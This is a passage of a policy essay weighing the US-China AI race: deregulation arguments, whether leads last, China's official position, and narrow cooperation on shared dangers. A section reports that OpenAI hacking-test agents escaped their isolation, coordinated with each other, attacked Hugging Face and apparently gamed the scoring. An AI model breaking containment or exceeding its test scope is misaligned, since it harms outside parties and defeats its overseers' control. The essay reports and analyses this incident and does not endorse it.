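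Sacks has made the fourth premise his main argument against regulation. In August 2026 he attacked a proposed body that would test and approve models before release, calling it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait for driving licenses. He thought models would have to queue, and noted that aviation and drug regulators can take years to approve a product. "China's gonna win if we do this," he said, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account of his views.

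The next month, Sacks said much the same about a pause. He told CBS News that if American companies stopped all development, the Chinese would "race ahead", as reported in Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. He accepts that losing control of AI is a legitimate worry, but thinks companies have exaggerated it and that the responsibility is theirs: "If you can't control it, then don't do it."

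Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, predicted that "China will overlap us" if the government began regulating AI development (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). Two days later he ruled out a moratorium on AI for the same reason (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). In March he did, however, call for a single national framework to protect children and communities, so long as government resisted "the siren song of control" (Fox News, *Johnson says US will win AI race*).

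Johnson also said that companies should slow down if they wanted to, which is hard to reconcile with his argument. A voluntary slowdown would shrink the US lead as much as a compulsory one of the same length, so his objection must partly be to government control itself. Sacks's advice to companies that cannot control their AI raises the same problem, since a company that followed it would have to stop.

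Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, accepts that China is catching up but denies that regulation is the cause. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, he says Washington should consider working with Beijing. Sacks answers such arguments by saying that a close race leaves no room for delay. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, he said it showed that Trump had been right to cancel Biden's order on AI, which Sacks thought had burdened American companies without regard to whether China would burden its own.

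How much harm a delay does depends on its length and on the size of the lead. A six-week safety test would barely matter to a country a year ahead, but it could matter a great deal to one two months ahead. Sacks's comparison with drug approval is based on a delay of years, which few countries could accept in a fast-moving field, so it does not show that every test would cause too long a delay.

The premise is most convincing against a complete halt by one country. Even Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues. The premise is much weaker against a slowdown that both countries accept, because neither would gain on the other. Sacks has some support for doubting that China would stop. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that China's government has rejected calls to slow down as an American attempt "to assert its technological dominance".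 Many supporters of the race add that nobody could check whether China kept a promise.

Companies also have commercial reasons to repeat this premise. In 2024 a campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". Transformer recounts that in 2017 Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, told American intelligence officials that China had begun an AGI "Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding. One official concluded it was a sales pitch. Transformer is not neutral, since its main funder also backed research groups that influenced Biden's policy on China. The premise may still be true, but these interests are a reason to seek evidence from people who do not profit from it.

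### The price of losing

Supporters of the race see spending on AI as an investment. Cruz says the winner will receive "trillions and trillions of dollars of investment" and millions of jobs. The Action Plan promises an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once". If AI delivers even part of that, data centers that look extravagant now could pay for themselves.

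The trillions Cruz cites are spending, not profit. The jobs are a gain from winning only if they would otherwise have gone to China or not existed.

A better answer is that some of the spending works as insurance. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the rivalry leads the United States to waste $500 billion on work that others are also doing, and that losing the race would cost it $10 trillion. The waste is worth accepting if it lowers the chance of losing by more than five percentage points, since 5 percent of $10 trillion is $500 billion.

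But even a very large potential loss justifies extra spending only if the spending makes that loss less likely. China can respond by spending more as well. If the two efforts cancel out, both countries will have spent more without reducing their chance of losing.

The two versions of the race also differ greatly in how bad it would be to lose. Aschenbrenner called for a trillion-dollar build-out of compute and energy, which seems cheap if the alternative is the end of the free world. That reasoning sets no clear limit on spending, because almost any sum would be worth paying to preserve a country's independence. In a race for markets, a country whose companies fall behind in one decade can win customers back in the next, so anyone who expects a long contest has to justify the spending by what it earns.

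## The case that the race harms both sides

Critics of the race between the United States and China think the winner would gain less than racers expect and that both countries would be in more danger. They argue that AI advances spread too quickly for any lead to last, and that the company that first builds a much more capable system will not keep most of the gains. They also argue that racing shortens safety tests and gives people reasons to hide information, and that each government's fear of the other's lead could push it into an attack. Not all of these critics want the two countries to stop competing.

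If the claims about leads and profits are right, there is less reason to race. The claims about testing and attack count against racing even if winning is valuable, because a country can win the race and still suffer an accident or a war.

### Why a lead might not last

Rivals can copy a published method, hire researchers away, download an open model or steal a closed one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Alvin Wang Graylin points out in *The AGI Windfall Mirage* (2026) that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years.

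The nuclear example shows that even a closely guarded technology spreads. But the atomic bomb did not help its owner invent the next weapon. If AI speeds up AI research as much as some supporters of the race expect, a four-year lead like the one the US had with the bomb would be far longer than the leader needed.

### Who would keep the profits

Graylin has worked in AI, chips and telecommunications for 35 years and now studies the economics of AI at Stanford University. He disputes a belief he attributes to many laboratory heads and investors, that the first company to reach AGI will capture a sum close to the pay of all white-collar workers. He puts that pay at about $9 trillion a year in the United States and $30 trillion worldwide. He finds evidence of the belief in the stock-market filing of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. About 80 percent of the company's $28.5 trillion target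 market is "enterprise applications", but the world spends only $5 trillion to $6 trillion on software and IT, so Graylin infers that the rest must be wages. Even if he is right, a target market is the most a company could hope to sell, not a forecast of its sales.

Low Chinese prices are the most direct threat to the windfall. DeepSeek charged $0.87 for a million tokens (word fragments) of output from its V4 Pro model, while OpenAI charged $30 for the same amount from GPT-5.5. Graylin compares frontier models to supercars in an economy that runs on buses and mopeds. On May 31, 2026, six of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many companies' models, were open Chinese models. But OpenRouter's users are the most likely to shop around, so the ranking probably overstates how readily other customers would switch.

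Anthropic's sales count against this argument. Its annualized revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $44 billion in May 2026, while much cheaper models were on sale. Graylin answers that businesses are rushing to try AI agents and have no close substitute yet for Anthropic's products, and he expects both conditions to end. They may, but a company whose product has no close substitute can charge a lot for it, so he is conceding that a lead pays while it lasts.

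He also expects the gains to pass to the companies that use AI. In April 2026 he and two colleagues published a study of 51 successful AI deployments. The median productivity gain was 71 percent where AI agents passed only some cases to a person, and 30 percent where people had to approve the AI's work. Most of the hardest problems were reorganizing work and fixing data. The study suggests that a well-run company gets more out of the same model, but it doesn't show who keeps the money. A company that saves $1 million with an AI system might pay $10,000 for it or $900,000, depending on whether it could buy something similar elsewhere. This part of the argument therefore depends on the part about price.

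Competition among businesses that use AI should then lower prices for consumers. Graylin says that if AI lets bakeries make ten times as much bread, a $4 loaf will fall toward 40 cents and bread's contribution to GDP will collapse. But ten loaves at 40 cents still bring in $4. Revenue falls only if prices drop faster than sales rise. That would probably happen with bread, since people can eat only so much. It is less clear for legal advice or software, which many people would buy more of if prices fell.

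Graylin doubts that the economy will grow enough to supply the windfall. He cites a survey by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which the median forecast for American growth was about 2.5 percent a year through 2030. Even in a scenario where AI surpassed people at most tasks by 2030, the median AI expert expected growth of 5.3 percent a year up to 2050. Graylin is wrong to say that none of these figures doubles the normal growth rate, since 5.3 percent is about three times the official baseline he uses, 1.7 percent. The forecasts are far below Elon Musk's prediction that the economy will grow tenfold in a decade, but they still allow for very large gains.

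Customer loyalty looks weak in some markets. On the leaderboard of Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several companies, the top model changed nearly every month in 2025. Other customers find it harder to switch. Graylin reports that the Defense Department needs more than 12 months to certify a model, and that it reportedly planned recent operations in Iran with one that was already 20 months old. He argues that the best model gives a military little advantage if it cannot install it. The same delay would protect an approved supplier from competitors, unless politicians intervened, as they did when Washington blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026.

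The last mechanism is that demand levels off. Energy use per person stopped rising in rich Western countries in the 1990s, and Graylin expects the same of AI. Laboratories would then face falling prices and rising training costs without many new customers. However, AI agents can call on other models all day without anyone reading the results, so the limits of human attention may matter less than he thinks. Western energy use also grew for well over a century before it peaked, which gave oil companies a long time to make large profits.

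Almost all of this depends on a rival being close behind. A developer with no near competitor for several years could charge high prices because its customers would have no alternative. Graylin's case against the windfall is therefore only about as strong as the claim that leads do not last.

Graylin's case is also mainly about companies. His chief example is Cisco, which made networking equipment for the early internet. Its shares fell by more than 86 percent after the dot-com bubble burst and did not regain their peak until December 2025, even though the internet grew much as its enthusiasts had predicted. People who bought the shares at the top lost money, but the United States still got the internet and many companies that made fortunes from it. Similarly, an American AI laboratory could lose its profits to American users while the country as a whole gained. Graylin gives investors good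 reasons for caution, but a government that wants AI for its army could accept all of them and keep racing.

### Less testing, fewer shared results

Racing could make accidents more likely because testing takes time. A laboratory that believes a Chinese victory would be a disaster has a reason to release a model with known faults, since it will think delay is more dangerous than the faults. Rendall and colleagues fear a "race to the bottom" on safety practices and regulation.

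Companies do feel this pressure. Altman wrote in late 2026 that OpenAI had slowed its internal development, and that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It slowed down anyway, so competition had not made caution impossible. Much of the disadvantage was presumably relative to American rivals, and a truce between Washington and Beijing would not remove that competition.

Secrecy is the other worry. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo warned in 2025 that American developers were moving toward closed development and would keep their most advanced capabilities from the public, making it harder for foreign governments, including allies, to tell how close anyone was to AGI. He wants the industry to move eventually to open models, which would let outsiders see more but would also help anyone who wanted to misuse the models. Graylin,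 who wrote an earlier article with Triolo, worries about the spread of "many models we cannot recall".

Triolo also argued that export controls and blacklists would keep blocking progress on international safety rules. Events have partly contradicted him, since the two governments agreed on an AI dialogue and an incident channel in September 2026 while chip controls were still in force. Smaller effects are more plausible. Transformer reported that when the Action Plan appeared in July 2025, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said its opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

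### How fear could lead to an attack

Triolo's gravest warning is that the race to AGI could prompt China to act against Taiwan when it otherwise would not have considered doing so. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC produces the advanced chips that American laboratories use, and Washington keeps the best of those chips from China. American officials say that whoever reaches AGI first will hold a decisive strategic advantage. If Beijing came to believe this and saw American companies getting close, it would see a rival gaining that advantage with chips from an island that Beijing claims as its own. Triolo adds that either government might consider attacking the other's data centers, by hacking or by force.

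In this account, the risk depends on what each government believes about the other. Nobody can count AI capability the way satellites count missile silos, and the tests for it are imprecise. Rendall and colleagues expect the two sides to reach different conclusions about who is ahead. They also note that fear of a first strike could make a government quick to attack in a crisis, even if the fear was unfounded. The political scientist James Fearon is less worried, and argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal even against a superintelligent AI. If leaders believed him, they would have less reason to panic.

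Triolo's account is weakest on what an attack on Taiwan would achieve. The chips already in American data centers would keep running. A blockade would cut off new supplies, but Beijing would have to act well before AGI arrived for this to matter, when the evidence that it was coming was least clear, and would risk a war with the United States. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a more modest danger, that China, squeezed by technology controls, will look for leverage over Washington in places such as the Taiwan Strait. That is easier to imagine, because China could apply pressure without invading and no one in Beijing would have to believe in AGI.

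Many critics also say that China is not racing toward AGI, which is in tension with the warning that it might start a war over AGI. Both claims can hold only if Beijing changes its mind, because a government that attached little importance to AGI would not go to war over it. Edemilson Paraná, in Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), describes how the rivalry could escalate without either side wanting it to. American restrictions push China toward self-reliance, and Chinese advances then convince Washington that it needs tighter restrictions and faster development. Beijing Review is a Chinese state magazine, so it has an interest in blaming the restrictions, but the mechanism is familiar from earlier arms races.

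Triolo argues that the AI race adds to the danger Taiwan faces, though nobody can reliably estimate by how much. Ending the race would not make Taiwan safe, since Beijing's claim to the island is much older than the technology.

### The race as a sales pitch

*When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, helps explain why so many people in Washington favor the race despite these risks. It examines how technology companies have used the story of a race with China. Lu presented many of the findings in Transformer, which Hashim edits.

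Some companies that warned about China wanted contracts. The head of Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI, told a House subcommittee that China was far outspending the United States on AI. Palantir, a defense software company, pushed for a larger Pentagon AI budget on similar grounds. The Pentagon's annual budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The warnings may not have led to these contracts, because the Pentagon had its own reasons to buy AI.

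Other companies wanted fewer rules. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about the misuse of Facebook users' data, he told them that restricting work on facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. OpenAI's comments on the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds similar appeals in Anthropic's and Google's submissions. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), which analyzes Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, finds that industry witnesses linked light regulation with American values and that several senators then took up the idea.

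The tactic seems to work, at least according to those who use it. Responsible Statecraft reports that the investor Marc Andreessen has said policymakers who favor regulating AI start talking about beating China once he brings it up.

Companies can also use the same race to defend opposite policies. In Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Amodei says that selling advanced chips to China is "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, agrees that the most advanced chips should stay under export controls but sees an opportunity to spread American technology abroad. Both may be sincere, but their positions also suit their businesses, since Amodei's company competes with Chinese developers who need chips and Su's company sells chips.

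The race story can be true even if companies profit from it, and Lu accepts that some advocates have legitimate concerns. Whether China is close behind, and what it would do with a lead, depends on chips, models and Chinese policy, not on the motives of American executives. Researchers also disagree about how much of the story the companies are responsible for. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* holds that industry has been the main user of the idea since the mid-2010s, chiefly to resist regulation. He and Heeks, who reviewed the literature on an "AI cold war", trace it largely to officials and policy commentators who see AI as a matter of national security. Both accounts could be right, since lobbyists benefit from using arguments that officials already believe. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war, describes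 how domestic pressures can lock states into competitions as much as real strategic need does.

Critics of the race face the same kind of suspicion. *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research institute, attacks Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting two Chinese experts on AI governance at the Capitol. Beijing might well be pleased if Americans built fewer data centers, but that would not make Sanders wrong about AI's dangers.

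### China's official position

China's government rejects the language of a race. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said in June 2026 that AI should not be "owned by major countries, still less dominated by contest and rivalry", according to Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026). She pointed to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China launched in 2023, and to China's plan for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. China's stated aim is an "equal-footed" and "non-discriminatory" environment for developing AI, and this wording is also a complaint about American export controls.

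Xi has also repeatedly called for human control of AI, and China's internet regulator has updated its AI safety framework to stress the need to watch for progress that outpaces people's ability to control it, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*.

The official record on slowing down is less explicit than many headlines suggested. In September 2026, Guo Jiakun complained about fear-mongering when asked about calls from Amodei and others for slower development. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) quotes him calling for "open and inclusive development", but he did not say outright that China would refuse to slow down. According to Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*, the question also mentioned Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatened American security, so Guo may have been answering that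 as much as the call to slow down.

"Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, at a forum in Hong Kong in December 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI*. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, with mandatory reporting of incidents. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the session, pointed out that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross its limits. In that case, a rule like Gao's that covers only dangerous systems would do little to prevent harm.

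The panelists saw room for Chinese and American officials to work together on safety, and Gong wanted the two governments to agree on which accidents they must report. But the South China Morning Post noted that Bessent and He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen.

Chinese state media present American warnings about AI as a way to preserve dominance. A *Global Times* editorial on Amodei's essay, quoted by Mint, accused him of trying to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". It also claimed that shutting China out would raise the risk of losing control of AI. The accusation has some basis in Amodei's proposals, because he wants the United States to keep its lead during a slowdown, as NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* explains. A Chinese official could reasonably read that as a proposal for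 China to slow down while remaining behind.

### Whether China wants cooperation because it is behind

Supporters of the race can object that China calls for openness because it is losing. Open models, unrestricted chip sales and international rules that restricted the leader would all help whichever country was behind. On this view, Beijing would stop calling for openness once it took the lead.

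The objection fits the demand for openness very well, but it fits the rest of the position less well. If China only wanted time to catch up, it should have welcomed any call for American companies to slow down, yet Guo answered Amodei's call by complaining about fear-mongering. That is weak evidence of sincerity, because Amodei's call came with chip restrictions that would have hurt China. Beijing has also kept asking for joint governance since 2023, even as the gap between the two countries narrowed, by Graylin's account. But China is still behind, so this doesn't show what it would do if it were ahead.

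A better test is whether Beijing will accept duties that disadvantage it. It could report failures in its own AI systems or let foreign experts see how it tests models before release. It could also agree to limits on releasing its most capable open models, which would hurt Chinese companies more than American ones. So far it has agreed to set up an incident channel, but neither government has said publicly what the two sides would have to report.

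Even if China wants to cooperate because it is behind in AI, that doesn't show that the United States should refuse. Beijing may still be right that both countries need a way to keep AI under control, just as American companies that profit from warnings about China may still be right about China. China's self-interest matters more for how long an agreement would last. If China cooperated only because it was behind, it would lose that reason to keep its word once it caught up, so the United States would need terms that still held after that.

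## The case for competing while cooperating on shared dangers

Many people who want to beat China at AI also want to work with it on some of the dangers. They would let companies from the two countries compete over chips, models and customers, while the governments cooperated where an accident or misuse in one country could hurt the other. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) write in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that neither country is ready to slow down, but that they have plenty to talk about.

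Brundage and Werner (2025) explain the reasoning behind this position in *America First Meets Safety First*. They expected China to have very powerful AI eventually, even if it stayed behind the United States, because export controls could delay its progress but not stop it. People in each country would then be affected by the faults of the other's systems, whichever country was ahead. They point to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union competed for nuclear superiority and for sales of nuclear power technology, but also signed arms control agreements and set up hotlines.

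One modest form of cooperation needs no agreement. CBS News reported that Matt Sheehan calls it "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks from its own AI for the sake of its own security, whatever the other did. That could make a careless laboratory safer, but the governments would still have to talk for Beijing to learn that an attack from American servers was an accident.

### What the lead is for

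Supporters of this position disagree about why the United States should stay ahead, and so about what it should ask of China.

Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary under Biden, wants the United States to "outcompete China on the technology itself" while working with China on AI's risks (*Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI*, 2026). "China's not our friend," she said in July on the One Decision podcast (*US-China AI Race (ft Gina Raimondo), Kyiv Shakeup, Kash to Moscow*, 2026). She wanted a "managed competition" that the United States would conduct from a position of strength. She said experts on bioterrorism and cybersecurity had told her that the only real protection was to have the more capable technology.

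Raimondo was not sure the United States was winning. It had better chips and models, but she thought China was far ahead in getting people to use AI. Americans feared for their jobs and would keep resisting the technology until they saw a credible plan, which in her view included retraining and wage insurance. She also doubted that any country acting alone could compete with China. In New Delhi in October, she urged the United States and India to develop shared AI standards, according to ANI's *US, India must deepen cooperation on AI, semiconductors for shared security* (2026).

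Scott Bessent sees the US lead in AI as leverage over China. In May he told CNBC that he did not think there would be any talks if China were ahead. He said the United States would put its own "best practices" and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world", The Daily Signal reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. In June he threatened retaliation against any attempt to "weaponise supply chains", according to Seth. By November he was describing the talks more modestly, as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported. China has much more reason to exchange information than to accept a set of American rules.

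The researcher Samm Sacks asks for the least, since she thought Trump and Xi needed only to acknowledge shared risks. She is not David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI. In Marketplace's *Finding common ground in the U.S.-China AI rivalry* (2026), she describes two rivals with common weaknesses in catastrophic risk, control of AI systems and cybersecurity. Unlike Bessent's, her argument does not depend on American strength, so it would still apply if China took the lead.

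Dario Amodei's long-term aim is the most ambitious. He wants the US and China to put "a speed limit on the rate of AI progress", though he expects this to be very difficult, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Until then, he wants the democracies to keep as large a lead as possible so that they have time to slow down.

### Why Beijing rejects Amodei's terms

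Amodei needs China's agreement to slow everyone down, but the chip restrictions he also wants would keep China behind.

*China Daily*, a state newspaper, called his proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology research at the consultancy Trivium China, thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem.

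Chinese companies have another reason to refuse. American laboratories fear that AI will soon improve itself faster than people can control. Chan (2026) explains in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese developers, who have less computing power, think this is still far off. They are trying to speed up and close the gap, so Amodei is asking them to give up something they want now to avoid a danger they consider distant.

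Perhaps the democracies could slow down without asking China to do the same. *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) argues that China would probably slow down too. Chris Hyams used to run the job site Indeed and sits on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI guardrails. He cites an estimate that Chinese companies own 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and says much of their progress comes from distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

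Hyams may be right that an American slowdown would eventually slow Chinese developers who rely on distillation, but a company that learns from a stronger model can keep improving until it has nearly caught up. Chinese developers would therefore slow down only after most of the American lead had gone, and Amodei wants to keep that lead.

Brundage and Werner think it is unrealistic to expect that only the United States will have very advanced AI, and they want the US government to reassure Chinese leaders that it does not mean to destabilize their rule. Such reassurance might make an agreement easier to reach, but Chinese leaders would have little reason to believe it while American officials talked about dominance.

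### The attack on Hugging Face

Cooperation makes sense only where the dangers are shared. The clearest example is AI agents breaking into outside systems, which has already happened.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) by METR, a research organization that tests AI systems. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

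The attack lasted from July 11 to July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI did not discover until July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

Hugging Face was the direct victim, but China had a stake too. Developers often publish adapted versions of existing models, and Trivium China estimates that roughly 70 percent of those on the site are based on Chinese models. If the agents had altered Chinese files or stolen the passwords of people who upload them, companies in many countries could have ended up running tampered software.

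The two governments had not yet agreed on an incident channel. If they had, a warning to Beijing on July 20 could have contained:

- a statement that the agents came from a private company's test and that no American agency had ordered the attack
- the dates of the attack, and whether OpenAI had stopped all the agents
- the network addresses, accounts and software the agents had used, so that Chinese companies could search their own records for them
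- the files and passwords that might be at risk, so that Chinese developers could check the files and change the passwords
- the name of an official who could answer questions

The United States could have withheld the model itself and any unfixed security flaws. Beijing could have shared signs of the same agents in Chinese systems in return, and ordered Chinese hosting companies to cut off any servers the agents were using.

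The dates also show that a faster channel between governments would not have helped unless OpenAI had also noticed its agents' role sooner. For nine days after the attack began, OpenAI had not traced it to its own agents, so it could not have told Washington what to report. If the agents had broken into a Chinese power company instead, Beijing would have spent those nine days looking at an attack from American computers that neither OpenAI nor Washington could explain.

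Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about failures. In *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du point out that a company that reports a failure bears the burden and may expose weaknesses to attackers, while everyone else benefits. They argue that both countries still have an interest in containing such incidents before they spread through third countries and shared software.

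Governments could sometimes give a warning before an attack. CBS News reported that American researchers used AI in September to find a flaw in WeChat, a Chinese app with more than 800 million users. A government that learned of such a flaw could tell the app's owner, but the shared interest has limits because its spies might prefer to keep the flaw secret and use it.

### AI help with biological weapons

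Brundage and Werner imagine someone using a language model with extra training in biochemistry to invent a new pathogen, then releasing the pathogen. If the disease were contagious, it could reach both countries wherever the attack took place. But anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, so an anthrax attack would mostly harm people nearby, and the other country would have less at stake.

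Raimondo says China does not want terrorists to have AI that could help with such an attack. She offers no evidence, but it is hard to see how an attack would benefit Beijing.

China could help most by testing its open models for dangerous biological knowledge and holding back any that would seriously help someone cause harm, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The United States could do the same with its own open models and share warning signs from its tests. Both governments could also make companies that sell synthetic DNA check their customers, and pass on the names of suspicious buyers.

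China would lose more by holding back models, since Chinese companies rely on open models to win users abroad. Schaefer describes open models as a geopolitical position for Beijing that perhaps only a major security incident would change. Judging by how China handled COVID-19, she also thinks it would close itself off after such an incident and not share what had happened. That would be a serious failure in an outbreak, when early information is most useful. Both governments want to prevent a biological attack, but that does not mean each would admit its own part in one.

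### Stolen models

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own computers and strip out its safeguards. In May, Bessent said the talks with China would try to ensure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Semafor's *Debatable*.

Suppose a criminal group stole the weights of Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws. Anthropic would lose control of an expensive product, and the group could use the model to attack banks anywhere. The Daily Signal reported that the US Treasury was already working with the 11 largest American banks in May to fix their weaknesses. Chinese banks might be less prepared, since Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos.

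If thieves in China stole an American model's weights, Beijing could arrest them and shut down their servers. But it would be tempted to keep a copy, because the model could help Chinese companies catch up. If Washington warned Beijing which server held the weights, Chinese spies would know where to look. Washington would be less tempted if the victim were Chinese, since many Chinese models are already free to download.

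The two governments therefore have a common interest in stopping the crimes but not in protecting the model. Washington could more safely share details of the attacks, such as the malware and the kinds of bank the gang was targeting, without revealing where the weights were. Beijing could do the same if the gang struck Chinese banks first.

### What worries China

Xi's warnings in June and July 2026 about losing control of AI concern some of the same dangers. In July he also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). China often makes this complaint about American blacklists and export controls, so Xi was accusing Washington of exaggerating other dangers while asking for help with loss of control.

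Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, published a warning in September that people could use AI to attack China's critical infrastructure, and he singled out Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. American officials have the same fear about their own infrastructure. Chen also saw a threat to China's "political and ideological security", but Washington has no reason to help with that because it would not want to protect the Communist Party from criticism.

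Most Chinese rules on AI deal with political and social risks. Chan lists deepfakes of leaders, forbidden statements about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, and chatbots that make people dependent on them. He sees limited signs that Beijing is taking larger dangers more seriously, especially cyberattacks and AI systems that run out of control, both of which were part of the attack on Hugging Face.

Some Chinese researchers warn about AI in much stronger terms than their government does. Yi Zeng, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, wrote in a paper shared with CBS News that the danger of human extinction from AI was "growing by the day". Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory was a highly reputable body working on AI safety, and that many Chinese companies agreed that AI needed regulation.

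Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, tracks this work by Chinese researchers and companies. Chinese researchers published roughly 60 percent more papers on the safety of frontier models in April 2026 than in June 2025. But only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release in the previous year, and American officials need those results more than the papers to judge how safe a Chinese model is.

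Concordia also finds that official concern is moving from what AI can say to what it can do, as agents become more common. Kwan Yee Ng, who leads its international work, told CBS News that a coordinated slowdown might be the wrong proposal to make to China. She suggested easier subjects, including good cybersecurity practice, misuse by terrorists, and technical details that could be discussed in low-level talks.

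### Whether cooperation gives away too much

Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, told Semafor that an AI channel with China would probably involve intellectual property theft. He was not sure China was a trustworthy partner. Senators' views did not split neatly by party. James Lankford, a Republican senator from Oklahoma, supported the talks, while Andy Kim, a Democratic senator and former diplomat, was open to them but wanted details.

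Zhang and Du reply that the United States need not trust China, share its frontier models or slow down. Their reply is convincing for simple warnings, since a list of network addresses would teach Chinese engineers almost nothing about building a better model. It is less convincing for the exchange of test methods that Bessent expects. A good test for biological danger may reveal which knowledge matters most, and an account of how agents escaped could help someone build agents designed to escape. Brundage and Werner admit that safety and capability are "deeply intertwined". Blumenthal's worry is a good reason to check each message's contents before sending it, but not to refuse to send any.

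China does not need official talks to learn from American models. The US government already accuses it of extracting capabilities from American systems, and distillation requires only access to a model's answers.

Beijing is suspicious too. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology. The Korea Times column proposes keeping the talks separate from the rest of the economic contest, so that neither side can use a catastrophic risk as a bargaining chip. The two governments have done nearly the opposite by putting their trade negotiators in charge of the AI dialogue.

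### Whether narrow talks excuse the race

People who want to slow AI down object instead that a hotline lets both governments look responsible while their companies build as fast as they can. They argue that warning Beijing after agents escape does nothing to stop the next escape. Trump agreed to the alert system in September but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

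Hyams calls the claim that guardrails would hand victory to China "a self-serving con". He notes that the administration making this claim also reopened sales of Nvidia's AI chips to China. On the Chinese side, Yuyuan Tantian wrote that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules applied equally to its own companies.

Supporters of narrow talks can reply that the talks are not blocking anything better. Neither government was offering to slow down before the dialogue began, so refusing to talk would have left the race just as fast and kept the warnings from being sent. But the talks could still do harm if politicians used them as a reason to reject domestic rules.

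Raimondo's version deals with this better than Bessent's because she wants American regulation as soon as possible, as well as cooperation with China. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, her approach would require rules on how companies contain their agents, while Bessent's could go no further than a message to Beijing.

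## Whether the race wastes trillions of dollars

The rivalry over AI could cost the United States and China trillions of dollars, but wasted data centers would probably be a small part of that. The rivalry would waste $1 trillion of the biggest American companies' spending by 2029 only if about 30 percent of that spending were both due to China and useless. The evidence suggests a much smaller share. Losses in the trillions are easier to imagine if the two countries stopped trading in technology or fought over Taiwan, though AI would be only one cause of either.

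### Where the figure comes from

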